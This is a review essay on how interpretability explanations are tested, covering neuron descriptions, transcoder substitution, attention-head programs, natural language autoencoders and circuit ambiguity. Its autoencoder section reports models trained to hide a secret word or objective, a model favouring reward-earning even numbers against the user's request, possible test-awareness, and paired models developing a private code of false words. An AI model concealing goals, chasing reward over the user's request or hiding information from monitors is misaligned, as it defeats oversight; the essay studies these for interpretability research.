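This work grew out of a method for scoring descriptions of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the feedforward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was highly active, with the activation on each token, and it wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text, using only the description and the text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

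Most descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and that most of those neurons were "not very interesting".

Correlation also ignores scale. If a neuron's true activations on three tokens are 0, 0 and 5, and the simulator predicts 0, 0 and 50, the correlation is a perfect 1. Putting an activation of 50 into the network could still do a lot of damage. Bills and colleagues therefore had a second score, much closer to a rebuild test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output probabilities move:

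ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the neuron fixed at its average)

A score of 1 means that the outputs stay the same, and 0 means that the simulation is no better than a constant. Calculating this score took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. The test also replaces only one neuron at a time, so it can't show what happens when many imperfect descriptions are used together.

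A high correlation turned out to be weak evidence that a description was accurate, even for a single neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They generated words and phrases that fitted each description, but only 64% of these activated the neuron. The descriptions also covered only 50% of the strings that did activate it. One neuron was described as responding to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday".

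The scoring procedure had missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with high activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to "2000". The mistake shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of catching it is about 0.5%.

Choi, Huang and colleagues later raised the scores considerably in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They trained a small model to act as the simulator, generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the best. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, these descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written ones. But they still scored each description on the 20 passages that activated the neuron most and only five random ones, so a description could be far too broad and still do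 well.

### Running the sentences inside a network

Simulating a whole layer is much harder than simulating one neuron. Paulo and Belrose replaced the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M with a transcoder of 32,768 features. For every feature and every test passage, they gave Llama 3 8B a one-sentence description of the feature and asked how strongly the passage's last token should activate it. For each passage, they adjusted the 32,768 predictions, kept the 32 largest, set the rest to zero and ran the rest of the network with these values. With 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions.

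They judged the results by comparing the loss with that of Pythia at earlier points in its training:

| Version of the layer | Loss comparable to Pythia trained on |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true activations | 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from sentences | 10–15% of the data |
| Layer's output set to zero | Similar to the sentences |

The transcoder had therefore caused much of the increase in loss before any sentences were used. Even perfect descriptions could only have brought the loss back to the 25% level. But using the sentences removed nearly all the performance that the transcoder had preserved, and the resulting loss was statistically similar to that from deleting the layer's output. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results.

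Paulo and Belrose also replaced only some of the features, leaving the others at their true activations. When they started with the features whose descriptions scored best, using the sentences was only slightly better than setting the same features to zero, however many they replaced. When they picked features at random, using the sentences was worse than zeroing them. A wrongly active feature can be worse than a deleted one because it adds misleading information that later layers use.

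### Why good descriptions weren't good enough

The main problem was false alarms. Specificity is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly calls inactive. A specificity of 99% sounds excellent, but on any given token only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active. The other 32,736 are inactive, and 1% of them is about 327. The predictor would therefore switch on ten times as many wrong features as there are right ones. The same calculation for other values, generously assuming that the predictor also finds all 32 active features, gives:

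| Specificity | Features wrongly switched on | Share of switched-on features that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

The actual specificity was around 80%. Keeping only the 32 largest predictions removes most of the false positives, but the right features must still outrank thousands of wrong ones to be kept.

This also explains why a description can do well in an ordinary test but fail inside a network. Paulo and Belrose scored their descriptions on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. With 80% specificity, a description is wrong about 20 of the 100 inactive passages. In the network, the average feature is inactive on more than 1,000 tokens for every one on which it is active, so the same error rate would produce far more false positives than true ones.

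Their adjustment to the predictions, called quantile normalisation, was meant to deal with this. For each feature, it ranks the predictions and replaces each one with the true activation of the same rank, so the largest prediction becomes the largest true activation, and so on down. If a feature is really active on one token in 1,000, only the top 0.1% of its predictions stay above zero.

Without this adjustment, simulating even 20% of the features badly damaged the model, and simulating all of them left it about as good as a model that had hardly been trained. The adjustment removed most of the false alarms and brought the loss down to roughly the level reached by deleting the features. But it also set many correct predictions to zero because they ranked too low.

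The adjustment also needs a lot of data. An average feature is active on one token in 1,024, so a sample of 10,000 predictions contains only about ten cases where it should be active, and the cut-off depends on those few. A sample of 1,000 made the loss much worse. When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the predictions to the true activations on the test passages themselves, the sentences did do better than deletion. They expect a larger sample to have a similar effect, but couldn't afford one.

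I wouldn't count that better result as a success for the sentences, because the adjustment then contains information about the answers. For example, a feature that is never active on the test passages can no longer cause false alarms, however bad its description is.

### Can better sentences fix this?

Paulo and Belrose suggest writing more specific descriptions by contrasting each feature with very similar ones. A later paper, McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), supports their diagnosis. McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label narrowed it down to about seven candidates.

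A simulator can't distinguish between two features with the same description, so it has to rank every passage in the same order for both. If the features are active in different places, the simulator must be wrong about at least one of them. The figures somewhat exaggerate the problem for a single layer, because many of the repeated labels belong to features in different layers. The labels also averaged only three words. But ten features at one location in one model were all labelled "she", so the problem also occurs within layers.

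McCann proposes testing a description on pairs of passages in which one passage activates the feature and the other activates only a similar feature. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also says that a description must distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

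*SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains a language model to write more precise descriptions. It checks each description by generating new text that fits it and measuring whether the feature responds. In one case, the existing description was "third-person singular verbs", but text containing such verbs didn't activate the feature. The new description was the word "Hates" in film titles, and text written to fit it activated the feature very strongly. This method directly checks for false alarms, as the substitution experiment needed to, but it can miss descriptions that are too narrow.

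The predictor may also have been part of the problem. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in January 2025. A current model might make much better predictions from the same sentences, but it still couldn't recover distinctions that the sentences leave out.

### Programs in place of attention heads

Code doesn't need a simulator because a computer can run it directly. In their study of neuron descriptions, Huang and colleagues had already suggested using code. They pointed out that a phrase like "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 and 2003 are included, so such explanations "often need their own explanations".

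In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had language models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, write Python programs that imitate attention heads. They covered every head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. For each head, the prompt contained sentences from a collection of simple children's stories and the attention weights between their tokens. Claude then wrote a function that takes only the text of a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. It could revise each program once, after receiving feedback on where the program did best and worst. The 1,664 programs, one for each head, cost about $150 in total.

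They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU). Writing A for the true weights and B for the program's, it is

IoU = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B)

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. Suppose a head puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens, and the program puts all its weight on the first. The smaller values are 0.7, 0 and 0, which add up to 0.7. The larger ones are 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3. The IoU is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, even though the program put 70% of the weight in the right place. In the same way, an IoU of 0.7 means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

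For nearly every head, the best program in the collection was one that Claude had written for a different head. In GPT-2, the average IoU was 0.46 for a head's own program and 0.61 for the best program in the collection, though the paper's main text gives the second figure as 0.69. So a small number of general patterns fit many heads quite well, and the best-fitting program for a head usually comes from searching many candidates rather than from analyzing that head.

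Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama with the programs, starting with the heads the programs matched best. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on the children's stories rose by as little as 16%. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so the loss rose by about 0.15. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, they could replace 30% to 40% of the heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

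The programs replace only part of each head. They determine which positions the head reads from, but the original weights still determine what information it takes from there and what it adds to the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose's sentences were similarly limited, since they predicted when a feature is active but not what effect it then has.

The programs also don't show how the network computes where to attend. A head in a late layer uses information that earlier layers have computed, while its program works from the raw text, sometimes using standard software for analysing grammar. A program could therefore match the head's attention perfectly but compute it in a completely different way.

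### How much better is this than deletion?

In one of two comparisons, Hayes and colleagues gave each head a program from a different category, such as a grammatical rule for a head that mostly attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This shows that it matters where these heads read from, but the baseline is easy to beat because bad attention can do far more harm than no attention.

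The other alternative, setting the same heads to zero, was much more competitive:

| Model | Perplexity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Programs better at every level tested | Nearly the same until about half the heads are replaced |
| TinyLlama | No difference below about a quarter of heads | Nearly the same until about a third are replaced |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Programs better at every level tested | Programs better overall |

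For GPT-2 and TinyLlama, most or all of the 30% to 40% result would have been the same without any programs. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture what these heads do. That conclusion is too strong, because if deleting a head doesn't change the answers, getting the same answers after replacing it with a program can't show that the program captured what the head does. The perplexity results are better evidence, especially for GPT-2 and Llama.

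Deletion probably does so well because many of these heads are attention sinks. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its weight somewhere. It often puts it on the first token, from which it reads almost nothing. A program that attends to the first token is easy to write and describes such a head correctly, but the behavior it describes has little effect on the output.

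Other researchers have found many heads like this. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 models and found that, on average, they could set more than 12% of heads to zero on a given input while keeping accuracy on a standard knowledge test within 1% of the original. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attended most to the first token. Removing many of these heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests only from 67% to 63%, but raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore stay fairly high while a model's predictions get much worse. Hayes and colleagues also used only 200 questions per test, too few to reliably detect a drop of a few percentage points.

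A harder baseline would be to fix each head's attention at its own average pattern, so that it no longer depends on the input. Hassid, Peng and colleagues did this with BERT and similar models in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), and could usually replace half of the heads with little or no loss. In RoBERTa, one of these models, they compared this method with deletion by changing every head at once. On a task of finding names in text, the original model scored 0.92, the model with average patterns scored 0.89, and the model with all heads set to zero scored 0.57.

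They trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which probably made up for some of the damage, so these numbers don't carry over directly to GPT-2 or Llama. But the numbers do show that a fixed pattern can work much better than deletion. A program that beats deletion may therefore have captured only a head's average pattern, and Hayes and colleagues don't report a comparison that would rule this out.

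### Why did code do better than sentences?

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that code is a better medium for explanations. Hayes and colleagues chose their programs by how well they reproduced the exact numbers that would go into the network. Paulo and Belrose's descriptions came from a general-purpose method, and a separate model had to turn them into numbers.

Attention is also easier to predict. A program that gets 80% of a head's attention right can misplace only the other 20%, because the weights always add up to one. Errors in a transcoder layer have no such limit, and the predictor must make 32,768 separate predictions for each token. Many attention heads follow very simple patterns, whereas a feature can be as specific as one word in film titles.

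A fairer comparison would test sentences and code on the same component and choose the best candidate in the same way. For example, someone could write programs to predict a transcoder's features, or have a language model predict attention weights from a sentence about each head.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt at precise rules for features in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads and used the model's weights to extract rules for when each feature is active. A typical rule is that a feature becomes active on "then" if "If" appeared earlier. Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description, and the rules worked less well in later layers.

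They also found rules that stop a feature from becoming active. In their illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal suppresses it. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer seemed to have such rules. People and language models usually describe a feature by looking at text that activates it, so they never see the cases where something suppressed it, and their description can end up too broad.

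Friedman and colleagues tested their rules by predicting whether a feature would be active, using equal numbers of strongly activating and inactive examples. They did not run the rules inside the network, where inactive cases are far more common and false alarms matter much more. A full description would also be very long. If each feature in Paulo and Belrose's transcoder needed 100 rules, that one layer would need more than three million.

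## Does recovering an activation from a sentence show that the sentence is true?

Recovering an activation from a sentence does not show that the sentence is true, because a sentence can contain enough information to recover the activation and still say false things about it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that recovered activations almost as well as usual, although Claude judged more than 99% of its claims to be false.

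That system was a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other turns the words back into an activation. It writes a new description for every activation, whereas each sentence in the previous section described one feature, and a predictor had to work out when that feature was active.

### How the round trip works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both models, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, from copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives the activation in place of one of its input tokens, along with instructions to describe it. The reconstructor receives only the description, and a trained matrix converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

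Training rewards only how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser tries out descriptions and becomes more likely to write the ones that led to the best reconstructions.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the reconstructions' squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. FVE measures how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description is true.

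To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first use supervised training on Claude's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. Both models go through this stage. They later penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from the style of those guesses. In early experiments without the supervised stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose.

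The supervised start alone usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions became more informative during training, using five tasks for which they could anticipate something the activation should contain. Scores rose along with the FVE for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model that only read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so a good summary of the input could also score well.

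The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description said the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that the passage never names. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for claims about finer details.

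False claims remained about as common throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. If good reconstruction depended on the claims being true, false ones should have become rarer. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to identify individual false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens rather than relying on single claims.

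### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A more demanding check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model was already planning the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's real activation.

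With a strong enough push, the model stopped using "rabbit" and instead rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a difference leaves the original activation in place, including everything the description missed. Replacing the activation entirely with one reconstructed from the edited text is closer to a rebuild. On Opus 4.6, this didn't change the rhyme. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the autoencoder worked at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The success on Haiku concerns only one activation in one couplet. To find out how much the model depends on what the descriptions leave out, researchers would need to replace its activations with reconstructions on ordinary text and measure the rise in loss.

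The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, though the edit added no mention of odd numbers. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

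### Identifying is not explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. The reconstructor needs only a description that identifies the activation, with enough clues to distinguish it from others, even if the description doesn't explain what the activation does in the computation.

In one example, a description says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents a decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs to recover the activation. Someone could then replace the second part with the claim that the activation represents an estimate of the reader's social class. The score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true. A good score therefore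 shows that the description is sufficient to recover the activation, but not that it is right about the activation's role.

Even a true description can identify what an activation represents without explaining its role in the computation. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas as an intermediate step. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives any information about how Texas enters the computation.

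Training removes some useless text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the supervised stage. The sentence disappeared in the first 12% of reinforcement learning, probably because descriptions had a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives no information about a particular activation. A claim about the model's purposes might disappear in the same way if it added no information. But a false claim that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, and then there is no incentive during training to remove it.

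### False descriptions that pass

The same researchers tested this by asking Claude to write false descriptions for the supervised stage. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on these and another on Claude's honest guesses:

| Descriptions used at the start | FVE after supervised stage | Final FVE | Claims judged true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
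| Deliberate falsehoods | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in FVE, but nearly all of the second autoencoder's descriptions were still false. It also reduced the share of the first autoencoder's claims that were true, which had been 21% after the supervised stage.

A few true words may explain much of the score. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it usually quoted the end of the passage correctly. Another autoencoder, whose supervised stage used only the paragraph about the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. Its later training may have added other information to that paragraph, but the result suggests that always guessing the average activation is too easy a baseline. Reconstructing the activation from only the last few words of the text would be a better one.

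Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much a single false claim in a description affects the reconstructed activation. The activations came from running Qwen2.5-7B on 40 recorded chatbot conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor turned several candidate descriptions into activations, which were compared with the true activation. The real description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the real one gave a closer match only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With so few examples, that difference could be chance.

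In one case, the rival changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Edits like this increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim was true.

These results make the problem broader than Šekrst and Geld suggest. Šekrst and Geld allow that reconstruction can support the part of a description that identifies the activation. But that part includes details such as whether a conversation concerned trademarks or copyright, and such a detail can be wrong while the description as a whole still picks out the right activation.

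### Can false words work as a code?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found an odder kind of failure in small models trained on made-up stories. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser described "Mia at the market carrying a mirror", yet the activation reconstructed from this description scored 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score by about 0.1, but replacing the true name "Mia" barely affected it. The verbaliser and reconstructor had evidently learned to use some false words as signals for something else.

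These words had little effect on a reconstructor trained separately from the verbaliser, but true claims still affected it. This is good evidence that the words were a private code. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so a code based on unusual phrasing is unlikely. But paraphrasing and translation preserve the meaning of a word like "market", so if the false meaning itself is the signal, they will preserve the signal too.

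It is less clear whether false details do this in large models. Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder and detected an effect on reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. The test often misses real effects, so the true share is probably higher. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result for a larger Qwen model. About 90% of the specific claims had no support in the text, yet replacing all the names, numbers and quotations lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the general themes lowered it by only 0.07.

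Both results can be true, because changing one name among many may make little difference, while replacing them all changes what the description seems to be about. For example, replacing Bing Maps and Redmond with Stripe Payment and Austin removes most of the hints that the text is about maps and Microsoft. So the false names may be clues to the topic without being an arbitrary code.

### Does outside evidence answer the objection?

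Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

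This is a good reply for that finding, because the search could have found nothing. It also shows that unreliable descriptions can be useful. But the evidence came from the training data, and it doesn't make the next description more trustworthy. A few successful case studies also can't show how often descriptions mislead researchers.

Tests with planted secrets give somewhat broader support. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They had an autoencoder describe how each model's activations differed from those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model with a hidden objective, and the agent could find the cause of the model's misbehaviour without access to the training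 data. In both cases the researchers knew the right answer in advance, and the descriptions contained information about it.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this kind of confirmation is missing where people most want to use the method, such as finding out whether a model secretly believes it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's responses had activation descriptions that mentioned a test, and in seven of these the model's responses never mentioned one. The share generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the activations towards those from a prompt that announced a test. But an activation that only represents "this prompt looks artificial" might respond in much the same way, so the experiments show that the descriptions track something related to being tested, but not whether that is a belief.

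So the reply defends many of the paper's findings but concedes the main point about the score. A high FVE can't replace an independent check, even when no such check is available.

### Checking the claims themselves

Accuracy can improve if training rewards it directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes adding a reward for names and numbers that appear in the original text. The share of names and numbers that did appear there rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419). The false details were therefore not necessary for good reconstruction. But the reward checks only whether a name appears, so a description could name the right person and still say something false about them.

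No such lookup exists for claims about what an activation does. For these, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim, reconstructing an activation from each version and adding the difference between the two to the model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, researchers can check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true. Some claims will remain ambiguous even after this test. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation could represent a belief about rewards, the instructions themselves or a tendency towards certain answers, and any of these could produce the same result.

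## Is a successful rebuild enough for understanding?

Copying a network's weights rebuilds it perfectly but doesn't explain how it works. The copy has the same outputs and activations on every input and reacts the same way to every ablation, so it passes any test that only compares the two networks. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers already have all of a network's weights and can compute any activation. In one sense they have a complete description of the network, but they still can't say how it recognises a cat.

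Perhaps an explanation also has to be short. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least so far, people have needed compact descriptions to understand anything. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. But being short isn't enough either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a zip file, which is smaller than the original file and restores it exactly, but is probably no easier to understand.

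Training code is short and readable. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Anyone who runs the same code on the same data, from the same random starting point, gets essentially the same network without copying any trained weights.

They argue that knowing this recipe is a real kind of understanding. Someone who knows how a network learns can build variants, apply the method to new problems and predict the effects of some changes, while the finished weights alone are of little use beyond the original task.

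But the training recipe explains where the network came from, not how it reaches an answer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues could decompile only one of the ten counting networks they trained with the same recipe, and nobody could have told which one from the recipe. The recipe is also short only if it excludes the training data. Lillicrap and Kording say that most of the information in a trained network comes from the data, which nobody could take in by reading.

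### Many explanations for one network

Even an explanation that does describe a network's internal steps may be one of many that pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

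- **Circuit first:** they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.
- **Algorithm first:** they started with a way of building XOR from simpler gates, then looked for groups of neurons that behaved like those gates under interchange interventions.

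The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second search covered only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

An invented network shows how this can happen. It has inputs a and b and four neurons:

- p = ReLU(a − b)
- q = ReLU(b − a)
- r = ReLU(a + b)
- s = ReLU(a + b − 1)

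The network outputs 1 if p + q + r − 2s is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | p | q | r | s | p + q | r − 2s | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only p and q and the circuit with only r and s both get every answer right. The first computes "a without b, or b without a", and the second computes "at least one, but not both". The labels can also be ambiguous. The values of r in the table fit an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as true, and an AND gate if only 2 does.

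Stricter tests remove some of this ambiguity. Each of the two circuits is incomplete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because the network still works without it. An intervention also rules out the AND label. If r is an AND gate, its values of 0 and 1 both mean "false", so swapping them should not change the output. But changing r from 0 to 1 on the input 0, 0 raises the score to 1, and the output becomes 1. Many of the 45,543 explanations might fail tests like these. The 159 matches are more worrying because they had already passed an intervention test.

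The problem became worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These figures leave out networks for which a search found nothing. The algorithm-first search found exactly one explanation for fewer than 2% of the networks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity.

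It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing a network's outputs can't rule out many explanations. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so a language model, which has far more to do, might have fewer. But it also has far more parts, which could allow more. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers were about as small as the XOR networks.

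### Can the translation do all the work?

Interchange interventions require a translation between the network's activations and the variables of a simple algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes trivial if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

In a typical test, researchers use a reversible function to rewrite a layer's activation as a list of numbers. Some entries stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researchers replace those entries with their values from another input, reverse the function and run the rest of the network. They usually allow only linear functions, such as rotations.

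Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function. They show that every algorithm for a task then perfectly matches every network that solves the task, as long as:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can
- different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

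Roughly, the second condition means that an activation identifies the input it came from. A complicated enough function can therefore work out the input from the activation and then compute the algorithm's variable. After the swap, the reversed function can choose an activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The match is perfect, but the translation has performed the algorithm's computation.

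Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They used the indirect object task with Pythia language models of up to 410 million parameters. Their simple algorithm records which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With a small neural network as the translation, the algorithm correctly predicted the results of 100% of interventions, even in untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network can do the task and they can't.

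Allowing only linear translations helps a lot. The algorithm then came close to a perfect match only after the 410-million-parameter model had finished training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and they may not always do so. Even a linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the translation may have learned part of the task itself.

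Testing on unfamiliar data is another safeguard. The complicated translation worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on sentences with names absent from its training data. An ordinary test on held-out data would have missed this problem. Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for how complicated a translation may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

The same concern applies to any rebuild test that uses a trained translator, including the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder.

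### What can researchers prove about an explanation?

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves limits on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can differ from the part of the model it imitates when someone rewords the input. Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that explanations are impossible, trivial or ambiguous.

For a given sentence and layer, they define a region that contains the activations for many rewordings. Verification software then calculates an upper bound, δ, on how much any entry of the substitute's output can differ from the true value anywhere in the region. They also search the region for the largest error they can find, which gives a lower bound on the maximum error. In GPT-2, both bounds were higher in later layers, so the substitutes really do get worse there.

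The features also changed a lot when the wording did. In one example, the most active features were about growing a pathogen, but after a paraphrase they were about workplace culture. In the worst layer of GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could change more than half of the 20 most active features. The features may still be accurate, because such replacements also changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time.

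Retraining one autoencoder with the verification in mind reduced the proven gap by about 90%, but there were still only two or three of the top 20 features that Ladner and Althoff could guarantee would survive rewording. They can also verify only one layer at a time so far. More importantly, a small gap guarantees only a close match, which doesn't show understanding, since a copy of a feedforward layer's own weights would have a gap of zero.

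In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it allows and how high an accuracy the proof guarantees. This penalises copying, because someone who has only the weights can prove the accuracy only by running the network on every input, which makes the proof long.

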